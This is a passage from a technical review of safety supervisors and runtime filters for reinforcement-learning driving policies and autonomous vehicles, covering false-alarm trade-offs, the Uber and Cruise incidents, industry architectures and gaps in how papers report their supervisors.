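Removing this pause would not have been enough. The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². If it had started braking at once under this limit, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. (Both estimates assume that the brakes follow commands exactly.)

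Old information has a similar effect to slow brakes. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, train a camera-only filter for a wheeled robot by having it copy a second filter that runs in a simulator. They limit the second filter to what the robot could work out from three recent images, so its estimate of a person's velocity can be out of date if the person turns or leaves the camera's view. Treating that estimate as exact would make the filter overconfident. They therefore reduce the safety margin h to

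h̃ = h − β·σ_h,

where σ_h is the uncertainty in the margin caused by the uncertain velocity, and β sets how cautious the filter is. They keep the assumed velocity error fixed even when the person stays out of sight for longer, because a growing error would make the robot too cautious.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A supervisor that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If it vetoes 1% of safe actions, it intervenes needlessly about 360 times an hour, or once every ten seconds on average. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, only 3.6 an hour are real hazards, so about 99% of interventions are false alarms. Successive decisions use nearly the same data, so false alarms tend to cluster, but even if they came in bursts of ten, passengers would not accept 36 bursts of needless braking an hour.

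The obvious response is to loosen the threshold, but safe and dangerous situations often produce overlapping risk scores. Suppose that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the average dangerous situation scores four standard deviations higher than the average safe one. The supervisor vetoes every action above the threshold:

| Share of safe actions vetoed | Needless vetoes per hour | Share of dangerous actions passed |
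|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 36 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 39% |

Each time engineers adjust the threshold to cut false alarms tenfold, the supervisor misses more of the dangerous actions. Changing the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, engineers need better sensors or a better check, so that the scores for safe and dangerous actions overlap less.

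A supervisor can also wait for confirmation before it intervenes. If errors were independent, requiring two vetoes in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and delay the intervention by a tenth of a second. Errors aren't independent, so the real benefit is smaller and designers may choose a longer wait. Uber introduced its one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

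Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it had lowered its cars' top speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. Braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of that at 45 mph, so the software can wait for clearer evidence before it has to brake hard. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

Needless braking also endangers the drivers behind. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Unexpected braking could explain this, but rear-end crashes are common among human drivers too, so the count doesn't establish the cause. A supervisor can reduce this risk by braking gently on weak evidence and hard only on strong evidence, as the safety cages described earlier do.

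The opposite error, a missed hazard, can persist in a large commercial fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls came days after California barred the cars from its freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Although these cases don't show that a separate supervisor failed, they show a limit of checks based on distance, because a car can enter an empty closed lane while keeping a safe distance from other traffic.

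### When one-step filtering disrupts a learned manoeuvre

An intervention can also make the situation worse by interrupting something the policy was doing well. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this with simulated delivery drones. About 65 drones fly along fixed routes that cross and merge. A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides every second whether each drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counts as a near-collision.

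The policy trained with accurate positions. Zongo and Wei then corrupted the satellite navigation data so that dangerous encounters looked safe, with errors of up to 60 metres in position and 2 m/s in speed. They compared two kinds of supervisor. Both first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation that is consistent with the corrupted data:

- Action filtering tests the policy's action in that situation and replaces it if it fails.
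- Observation filtering gives that situation to the policy as its input and carries out whatever the policy chooses.

The action filter uses a control barrier function, a type of safety margin introduced earlier. Here it is

h = ‖r‖² − 100² + α·(r·v),

where r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity. The product r·v is negative when they are getting closer, and α sets how much this matters. An action passes if h keeps at least 80% of its value over the next second.

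Action filtering brought almost no improvement. At the most cautious setting for navigation errors, the filter overrode nearly every decision even when the data were only slightly corrupted, but it did not reduce near-collisions. Raising α to 10 seconds brought near-collisions back up towards the rate without a filter. At 20 seconds, the rate was worse than without a filter according to the paper's text, but only approached that rate according to the caption of the corresponding graph.

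A calculation with this formula shows how a filter can cause such harm. Suppose aircraft A is 230 metres from a crossing and aircraft B is 530 metres from it on a perpendicular route, both flying at 20 m/s with accurate position data. If neither changes speed, A crosses first and they pass 212 metres apart. With α = 5 seconds, holding speed passes the test. With α = 20 seconds, only slowing A down passes, because this reduces the closing speed over the next second. But slowing down also makes A reach the crossing later, when B is closer. The test makes A slow down in the next two seconds as well. If both then held their speeds, they would pass only 88 metres apart, which counts as a near-collision.

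Zongo and Wei explain their results in a similar way. The policy had learned sequences of actions that resolve encounters over many seconds, and a filter that looks one second ahead interrupts them. Observation filtering leaves the sequences intact. The table gives near-collisions per simulated episode at a middle setting, which moves each aircraft's apparent position up to 42 metres towards the other along each map axis.

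| Corruption of navigation data | No filter | Observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all levels of corruption, near-collisions fell by 90%, but with accurate data they rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode because the filter made safe encounters look dangerous. Each setting ran for 100 episodes, so the rise was from about two near-collisions to about eight.

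The result applies only partly to cars. A driving policy can also learn manoeuvres that take several seconds, such as speeding up to merge ahead of a lorry, and a filter that tests only the next moment could interrupt them. This is a reason to use longer predictions or a properly computed safe set, neither of which the study tested. Its filter used a hand-designed formula and could choose among only three speed commands, and the policy had never trained with the filter.

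Observation filtering would also be harder to apply on a road. The aircraft broadcast their positions, so the filter can shift each one by a known maximum error. A car may fail to detect a pedestrian, leaving no position to shift. Zongo and Wei also acknowledge that only action filtering can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy. If the policy responds badly to the corrected input, an observation filter cannot stop it. For a car, a reasonable compromise would be to give the policy cautious estimates and keep an action filter as a last resort, but the study did not test this combination.

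### Fallbacks that cause harm

A supervisor can correctly recognise that something is wrong and still respond with a dangerous manoeuvre. After a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, it stopped. Its software could respond to a collision with an emergency stop or, less drastically, by pulling over to the outermost lane. The software selected the second response because the collision detector had reported a side impact.

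The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The car set off again and reached 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. According to the analysis in Cruise's filing, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

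Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, since a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. It is safe only if the car has checked that nobody is underneath it or in its way. One remedy is to keep the car stationary after any contact until a person or an independent sensor has confirmed that nobody is there. That would leave more cars blocking traffic after harmless bumps, but moving could do much more harm.

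Stopping in the lane can also be dangerous, as an outage in Wuhan, China, showed on 31 March 2026. Driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped abruptly in the streets and turned on their hazard lights, according to ACS's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic*. A traffic police officer quoted by GDN Online put the number at 100 or more. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway and led to minor collisions. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of vehicles hitting some of the taxis from behind.

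The police had not established the exact cause when these reports appeared, but the outage shows a risk that tests with a single car would miss. A stop that is acceptable for one car can block a city's roads when a shared fault triggers it in a hundred cars at once. According to eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan*, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also caused Waymo's cars to stall and block traffic.

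A car can limit this risk by choosing a fallback that matches what still works. In the scheme described in Cruise's filing, the car pulls over at the side of the road after a moderate malfunction. If the main driving system partly fails, a secondary system slows the car gradually and steers it out of places such as intersections. The car stops quickly in its lane only after a total loss of the main system. This scheme works only if the car diagnoses its own condition correctly. In San Francisco, the software did not register a malfunction until 5.8 seconds after the impact, when the car had already been dragging the pedestrian for about four seconds.

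## Supervisors in robotaxis and production cars

Companies that build automated cars describe their supervisors mainly in blog posts, keynotes and investor presentations. These sources show where a safety layer sits and what it is for, but contain few of the numbers found in research papers. Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye each describe a separate safety layer, while Tesla and Wayve argue for a single network.

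How much a car relies on its safety supervisor depends on its level of automation. At level 2 of the industry's scale, a human driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. At level 4, the car drives without human help within set limits, such as one city.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, outlines the software in the company's driverless taxis. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and other learned features. A second, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third, the "world decoder", uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. A "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" then verifies the trajectories.

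Waymo first trains large models, then trains smaller ones that fit in the car to reproduce their behaviour. The driving model learns partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with another model, the Critic, evaluating its driving. The Critic also flags poor driving by the taxis on the road. Waymo generates better alternatives for those situations and adds them to the training data.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (26 August 2026) describes the layer again, now calling it "independent" and "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. If a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

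A check can be both "hard" and "AI-based" if it enforces a fixed limit using a learned model's predictions. Software can calculate whether a car can stop within 30 metres, but it has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. A learned model may make that prediction better than a fixed rule, though it could still be wrong. Waymo does not explain which parts of its check are hard and which are AI-based.

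It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is. The December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the world decoder, the network that also generates the trajectories. If the layer relies on these signals, one error in the decoder could make both the trajectory and the check on it wrong. The layer may have other inputs, but Waymo doesn't list them.

Neither post specifies what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory. It might brake, follow a stored plan or request another trajectory from the driving model. Waymo also gives no thresholds or intervention rate.

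### NVIDIA's two driving systems

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that its DRIVE AV software, a level 2 system, would debut in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, with a US launch expected by the end of the year. An end-to-end model, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, does the main driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" runs beside it. In the announcement, NVIDIA says its models learn from recorded human driving and synthetic data but does not mention reinforcement learning.

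Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained the arrangement in a keynote on 5 January, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. The end-to-end model, Alpamayo, and the classical system both run all the time. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when its confidence is high that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely. Otherwise, control goes to the classical system, which Huang called simpler, safer and fully traceable.

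The fallback is therefore a complete second driving system. When the evaluator rejects the model's plan, the car doesn't have to brake, because the fallback has already produced another one.

RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA demonstration, gives a different account of how the car chooses. It says Sarah Tariq, an NVIDIA vice president, stated that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. The difference matters if the model confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one. An evaluator that tests only confidence would leave the model in control, while one that compares paths might reject the plan if the classical system had detected the barrier. The word "usually" is the only indication of how often the classical system drives.

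The two accounts also disagree about the hardware. According to RoboHorizon, both systems run on a single Orin chip, whereas Huang spoke of "dual Orins". With one chip, a hardware fault could stop both the driving system and its backup. By June 2026, NVIDIA was describing a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions so that failures elsewhere can't reach the vehicle controls. This layer contains software faults but would not help if the only chip failed.

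Huang said that every line of code in the system is safety certified. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the operating system conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed DRIVE AV against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. NVIDIA also calls the classical perception and planning stack "safety-certified" on its product page. None of these statements mentions the evaluator, although it decides which system drives.

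NVIDIA's wording has changed over the year. In June it described "deterministic, rule-based functions" that include automatic emergency braking. Its later page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". It is unclear whether these terms all refer to the same component. NVIDIA has not published the confidence threshold, how the evaluator measures confidence, or what happens if neither system has a safe plan.

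### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Mobileye, the company behind the RSS distance rule, publishes more about its logic. Its investor slides describe how three systems share a task, using lane detection as the example. The primary predicts where the lane is, the guardian checks that prediction, and the fallback makes its own. The car uses the primary's prediction if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's if not.

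A majority vote would be simpler, but it works only for yes-or-no questions. Three systems can produce three different estimates of where the lane is, so there may be no majority. Another option is to brake whenever any one of the camera, radar or lidar systems signals a need to brake. This triples the probability of needless braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report from the CES trade show in 2025.

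With the three-part rule, the car uses a wrong answer only if at least two systems fail:

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly accepts it | Not used |
| Wrong | Correctly rejects it | Wrong |
| Right | Wrongly rejects it | Wrong |

If each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, each row has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². With ε = 1 in 1,000, that is at most 3 errors per million decisions, compared with 1,000 for a single system. But if low sun causes all three systems to fail at once in one decision out of 10,000, this adds about 100 errors per million.

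Mobileye also uses reinforcement learning. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, told investors in January 2026 that the company trains decision-making in simulations where many road users react to each other, and that these can reach a billion hours of training overnight (Schwiger, 2026, *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*). In the car, a fast layer steers, brakes and handles immediate safety dozens of times a second. A slower layer interprets unusual scenes and can only change the planner's priorities, for instance by making it yield more often.

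According to Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025), RSS supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned". This makes Mobileye the closest of the companies here to the research designs that combine a policy trained by reinforcement learning with explicit rules. But the post doesn't specify whether RSS checks each finished plan from outside or limits the planner while it works. It also doesn't give the braking limits and response times used in production cars, which largely determine how cautious RSS is.

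### Why a simple checker can help a complex driver

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained in 2017 why testing a whole system by driving it is impractical. To show that dangerous perception errors occur less than once in a billion hours of driving, a company would have to check the system on more than a billion hours, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

Splitting the system into three subsystems that vote reduces how reliable each one must be. The combined error rate is at most 3cp², where p is the error rate of each subsystem and c is 1 if their errors are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. With c = 1, the system meets the target of one error in a billion hours even if each subsystem errs once in about 55,000 hours.

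Suppose a driving model proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours, and a separate checker misses one in 10,000 of those proposals. A dangerous action then gets through once in 10 million hours. Engineers can test the checker on dangerous proposals created in simulation. If it catches all of about 30,000, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 10,000. Waiting for the model to produce that many on the road would take 30 million hours. The test is valid only if the simulated proposals resemble the mistakes the model actually makes.

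ISO 26262 turns this reasoning into a design rule. It grades safety requirements from A to D, the strictest, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. A developer may split a grade D requirement between two parts of a system. One permitted split applies the full grade D to the checker and only ordinary quality management to the neural network, which is hard to verify to grade D. The developer must show that the two parts are independent enough that no single fault defeats both.

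In a driverless car, the part held to the strict requirement may not be small, because the checker needs some way to perceive the road and the fallback must be able to bring the car to safety. Huang said NVIDIA's second stack took about five to seven years to build.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) reports simulations of designs with several parallel driving channels. In two-channel designs, collisions increased when the channels' perception was not independent, so that the same fault affected both. Adding a third channel kept the car driving more of the time, even though that channel had limited abilities.

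### Tesla and Wayve: safety inside the driving model

In a June 2026 talk, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, described the company's system (transcribed in CEO Interviews, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, 2026). One large network takes in camera video, sound, navigation data and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Each car has two chips with separate power supplies, and each chip runs a copy of the network. The copies cross-check each other, and if one chip fails, the other can drive.

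This protects against broken hardware, but much less against bad driving decisions, because two copies of a network with the same training are likely to misread the same scene in the same way. Elluswamy does not mention a separate module that checks the commands, but this is weak evidence that Tesla has none, because a short conference talk can leave one out.

Tesla trains its driving network on rare events selected from customers' driving. It also built a second network that generates video of what would happen after each action, so that the driving network can train in simulation. In a February 2026 talk transcribed by CEO Interviews, Elluswamy confirmed that Tesla penalises collisions in the simulation and said that explicit collision checks can detect them. An external supervisor could run similar checks in the car, but the driving network issues 36 commands a second, which would leave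 less than 28 milliseconds to check each one. The Robust Action Governor, the car-following supervisor described earlier, needed about 30 milliseconds on a desktop computer. A supervisor could instead check less often.

Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, also uses an end-to-end network. In Sequoia Capital's late 2025 interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, opposed adding a rule-based stack. He said such hybrids often "get the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity. He also said that more data alone would not make hallucinations go away, and that the architecture has to be "safe by design".

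Wayve has not fully explained how its design achieves this. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (December 2025) notes that a Wayve diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" but found no details of how it works. Wayve wrote in 2024 about an "Emergency Reflex" that it improves through simulation, which suggests a learned component inside the model. A February 2026 funding announcement on the site of Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, again mentioned a "safety-by-design architecture" without describing one.

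### Would a better model make the layer unnecessary?

The two sides agree on more than their marketing suggests. Waymo also trains its driving model end to end, which means that training uses errors in the final output to adjust every part of the network. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov thinks the term describes how a model is trained, not its architecture. The two sides disagree about whether anything outside the model should be able to overrule it.

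Waymo argues that large models make unpredictable mistakes and that a car can't undo an action. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. A separate layer can stop unpredictable mistakes, and engineers can verify that layer on its own. When NVIDIA launched its Halos safety system in March 2025, its lead self-driving researcher, Marco Pavone, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers test each component and then reason about the whole.

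*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the benefit of a fallback layer by testing a machine-learned planner with and without one in simulation. The layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. With the layer on, collisions were close to zero regardless of how mature the learned planner was. *SafetyNet* also lists the main reasons the layer rejected a trajectory, such as leaving the drivable surface or touching another road user's predicted path.

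Tesla's first argument against such layers is that information gets lost between modules. In CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy describes a car that meets a large puddle on a two-way road. It is sensible to go around the puddle using the oncoming lane, which a car should normally avoid, because the road ahead is visibly empty. Such trade-offs are hard to write as rules. In another example, a car ahead begins to spin away from the Tesla's path, and the network brakes at about 4 m/s² before that car has hit the barrier and bounced back. A check that only extrapolated the other car's current motion would not yet have predicted a collision.

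These are strong arguments against driving by rules, but weaker ones against a supervisor. A supervisor that tests only for collisions can approve both paths, so it doesn't have to decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding. But if it also enforces traffic law, as Waymo's does, it has to determine when crossing the line is acceptable. In the spinning-car example, the network acts before the supervisor is needed.

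A stronger objection is that false alarms make up a larger share of a supervisor's interventions as the model improves. If a supervisor wrongly rejects one safe proposal in 10,000 and one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, about half of its interventions are justified. If a better model makes one dangerous proposal in 10 million, the same supervisor raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real hazard. Each false alarm hands control to a fallback that probably drives worse than the model. Unless the supervisor improves along with the model, it will eventually cause more harm than it prevents.

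The companies' road statistics don't show whether an external supervisor makes a learned driving policy safer. Elluswamy said in June that driving with Tesla's system is twice as safe as driving manually, based on more than 10 billion miles. In customers' cars, however, a human supervises the network and can override it, so the figure doesn't show how safe the network would be alone. Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas would be a better test, but he gave no separate crash rate for them in the talk. Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system and doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo says it also tried purely end-to-end systems, which would be the most relevant comparison, but neither its August post nor the interview gives the results.

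Interpretability is sometimes offered as an alternative to a separate check. Waabi, which Axios groups with Tesla and Wayve, calls its end-to-end system "fully interpretable". Seeing why a model chose an action helps engineers correct the model later, but the explanation protects people on the road at the time only if something in the car acts on it.

### What standards and regulations ask for

None of the main standards requires a separate supervisor. ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards from faults in electronics and software. It permits separating the driver from the checker. It offers little help when a network works as built but still misidentifies a pedestrian.

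ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case. Under the standard, manufacturers identify the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A supervisor with its own perception is one way to reduce the risk.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A manufacturer that relies on a checker has to justify doing so, including the assumption that the driver and the checker won't fail together. The standard also calls for measurements, possibly including an intervention rate, that show whether the argument still holds once vehicles are on the road.

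The ISO and UL standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but UN regulations are binding in countries that apply them. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires automated lane keeping systems to perform an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent and to bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. It leaves the architecture to the manufacturer. Regulation No. 171 covers level 2 driver assistance, and UN working groups have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems.

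The ISO and UL standards do not require a company to publish its thresholds, intervention rate or fallback logic. The company gives the evidence to its own reviewers and to outside assessors. Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer gives the approval authority a description of the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer can keep confidential design material in its own files as long as the authority can inspect it. A regulator may therefore have access to details of a supervisor's decision logic that are not public.

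Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a company should be transparent about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. For an RSS-based supervisor, that would plausibly include the maximum braking assumed for the car ahead.

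## What papers leave out about their supervisors, and why

Readers of a research paper, unlike regulators, have only the paper and any code published with it. To rebuild a supervisor and judge whether it works, they need ten pieces of information:

| Detail | What a reader cannot know without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their errors | Whether the check would still work with real sensors |
| Rule and thresholds | How close to danger the car gets before the supervisor acts |
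| Horizon and update rate | Whether the car still has time to brake when the check fails |
| Model of other drivers | Which movements by other cars the check does not allow for |
| Replacement action, and whether the supervisor checks it | Whether an intervention makes the car safer |
| Behaviour when no action passes | What the car does in the worst situations |
| Intervention rate | How much of the driving the policy does by itself |
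| What the algorithm stores after an intervention | What the policy learns from a rejected action |
| Results with the supervisor on and off | Whether the policy or the supervisor prevented the collisions |
| Code | How the program handled whatever the paper leaves ambiguous |

The intervention rate is easy to define. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) writes it, in the notation used here, as

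IR = E[1(π(s) ∉ Aφ(s))].

The term in brackets is 1 if the policy's action π(s) is outside the approved set and 0 otherwise, and E averages it over the states that the supervised system visits. The paper treats a high rate as a sign that the policy and the supervisor are poorly matched. Measuring the rate takes one counter in the code, because the supervisor already has to decide at every step whether to intervene.

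### Seven driving papers compared

The table below checks seven papers against nine of the ten items. "Stated" means a reader could rebuild that part from the paper. "Partly" means the paper covers it but omits something necessary, and "not found" means the paper does not address it. In the last row, "stated" requires a test of the same trained policy with and without the supervisor.

| Detail | Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Baheri and colleagues, 2019 | Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020 | Kuutti and colleagues, 2021 | Evans and colleagues, 2022 | Liu and colleagues, 2022 | Jun and Joa, 2026 |
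|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their errors | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Rule and thresholds | partly | partly | stated | stated | stated | stated | partly |
| Horizon | stated | partly | stated | stated | stated | stated | stated |
| Model of other drivers | stated | partly | partly | stated | no traffic | stated | no traffic |
| Replacement and its check | partly | partly | stated | stated | partly | stated | stated |
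| When no action passes | not found | not found | stated | stated | partly | not found | not found |
| Intervention rate | not found | not found | not found | not found | partly | not found | not found |
| Stored for learning | partly | partly | stated | not found | stated | stated | does not apply |
| Same policy, on and off | partly | partly | stated | partly | partly | stated | partly |

The sample is seven hand-picked papers, six of them from 2019 to 2022, so it can't show how common each omission is or whether reporting has improved since.

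The table does not include code because a repository can exist even if the paper does not link to it. The papers by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff; Kuutti and colleagues; Evans and colleagues; and Jun and Joa do not link to their supervisors' code.

Several of these papers document their supervisors well. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff specify what happens when no manoeuvre passes and show mathematically that masking leaves the learning algorithm's objective unchanged. Their main omission is the physical limits they gave to SPOT, the program that predicts where other vehicles could be. They also don't say how often the policy chooses a manoeuvre.

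Kuutti and colleagues give every threshold of their safety cages and the simulation rate, 25 steps per second. Evans and colleagues plot the steering angle the policy proposed against the angle the car used, which shows the interventions becoming rarer. Because their reward is −1 per intervention, the learning curve also gives a rough count of interventions, but they don't report a final rate.

Liu and colleagues give enough numbers for a reader to find a weakness in their design. Their safety layer for intersections counts a state as safe when the time to collision is at least

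μ·t₀/η,

where t₀ is the simulation's time step, and μ and η are settings. In the first set of experiments, t₀ = 0.1 s, μ = 1 and η = 0.85, so the threshold is 0.12 seconds. At its top speed of 9 m/s, the car covers about one metre in that time, but it would need five metres to stop even if it braked at 8 m/s². In the second set, μ = 3 and η = 0.9. If the time step is the same, the threshold rises to 0.33 seconds, or three metres of travel, which is still too short to stop. Had the paper left out these settings, a reader could not have known that the layer acts so late.

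Nobody could do this calculation for Baheri and colleagues' highway supervisor from the paper alone. The paper gives the rule as a formula but doesn't give values for the minimum gap, the three time thresholds, the prediction horizon or the two penalties.

Jun and Joa's parking filter treats the car as a point and enlarges every obstacle by a distance d_safe to make up for the car's size. Jun and Joa give the horizon, the time step and the car's dimensions, but not d_safe, which determines how narrow a gap the car can use. They also don't describe what the car does if the filter finds no safe trajectory.

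All seven papers name the supervisor's inputs, but none reports how large the errors in those inputs were. The errors may have been zero for simulated cars. Evans and colleagues used a real racing car that estimated its position from sensor data, so its inputs certainly contained some error.

The 2025 paper *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* is a borderline case and is not in the table, because its mask ignores other vehicles and only limits how far the steering can change in one step. The paper specifies the mask completely, down to the formula that numbers each action, so a reader can work out that it always leaves the policy at least six of the 22 or 42 actions.

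### A review of about 100 studies

Papers in a larger sample also rarely report the intervention rate. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 peer-reviewed papers that use the CARLA simulator. They counted 95 different evaluation metrics and tabulated those that appear in at least five studies. The table includes success rate, collision rate, reward, average speed and lane deviation, but not intervention rate. The review does not list all 95 metrics, so a few studies may report it.

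Delavari and colleagues also note that some frameworks leave collision avoidance to an external "safety shield", which separates safety from learning. A policy in such a framework can have a good collision rate without having learned to avoid collisions. They cite only one paper for this, and they write "often" instead of "some" in their summary table, so their review doesn't show how common the practice is.

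The review also warns that simulations tend to be too idealised. Simulated cars steer and brake exactly as commanded, which makes safety margins look larger than they would be on a road. Long intervals between control updates can hide failures in which a command arrives slightly too late. The review again cites one study, but the argument applies to any supervisor with a narrow margin. In the earlier queue example, the car could stop with one metre to spare. At 20 m/s, an unmodelled delay of 0.05 seconds uses up that metre.

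Outside driving, some recent papers do report how their supervisors behave. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots how often its shield used a fallback in each training episode. The plot helped explain a surprising result in one test environment, where the shield used the fallback most of the time. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports the share of actions each shield allows, how many requests it can process per second, and how safe each agent is without a shield. In one drone task, the unshielded agents' scores range from 0.014 for a timid agent to 0.962 for a random one, where lower appears to mean safer. Readers can see from the table that a shield has much less to do for the timid agent.

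Nobody appears to have measured how completely papers on safe reinforcement learning describe their supervisors. The closest study, *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), analyses how 72 papers from several fields represent risk. It encourages researchers to give "explicit and detailed accounts of risk", but it covers only how papers define danger, which is one item on the list above.

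### Possible reasons for the omissions

It also seems that no one has surveyed researchers about why they left these details out. The papers provide some evidence for and against each explanation, but they can't show anyone's motives.

Page limits are a poor explanation for most of the missing details, which would fit into a sentence or a row of a table. Kuutti and colleagues had 18 journal pages and still specified neither the intervention rate nor which action the algorithm stores, while the much shorter paper by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff covers more of the list. Page limits may explain why a short conference paper lacks a long derivation or a full description of its supervisor.

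Researchers whose main interest is learning may treat the supervisor as a supporting part, describing it briefly and the learning algorithm carefully. Baheri and colleagues' paper fits this explanation. It lists ten training parameters in a table, including the learning rate and the number of neurons, but gives no values for the thresholds that determine when the supervisor intervenes.

Delavari and colleagues found similar omissions in how papers describe other parts of their experiments. Two of the papers they reviewed mention CARLA without specifying the map or the driving scenario, and the review connects this with a focus on new algorithms. So papers may not be leaving out details only about supervisors.

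This explanation works less well for the intervention rate. The supervisor is the main contribution in the papers by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff and by Jun and Joa, but neither paper reports how often its supervisor intervened.

Some details are missing because they appear in an earlier paper. Baheri and colleagues don't give values for the minimum gap and the time thresholds, but they state that their work builds on the Ford supervisor by Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, who do. The values may not be the same, because the design changed in at least one respect. The Ford policy chose among twelve actions, while Baheri and colleagues' policy chose among eight.

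A citation is enough if the cited work contains the numbers and the new paper states that it uses them unchanged. Kuutti and colleagues took their cages from their earlier paper and printed the thresholds again, which takes only a few lines and removes doubt about the values used. A shared public program would also help. CARLA now includes a safety module based on RSS, Mobileye's set of distance rules. A paper using this module could specify its whole rule with a version number and a list of parameter values.

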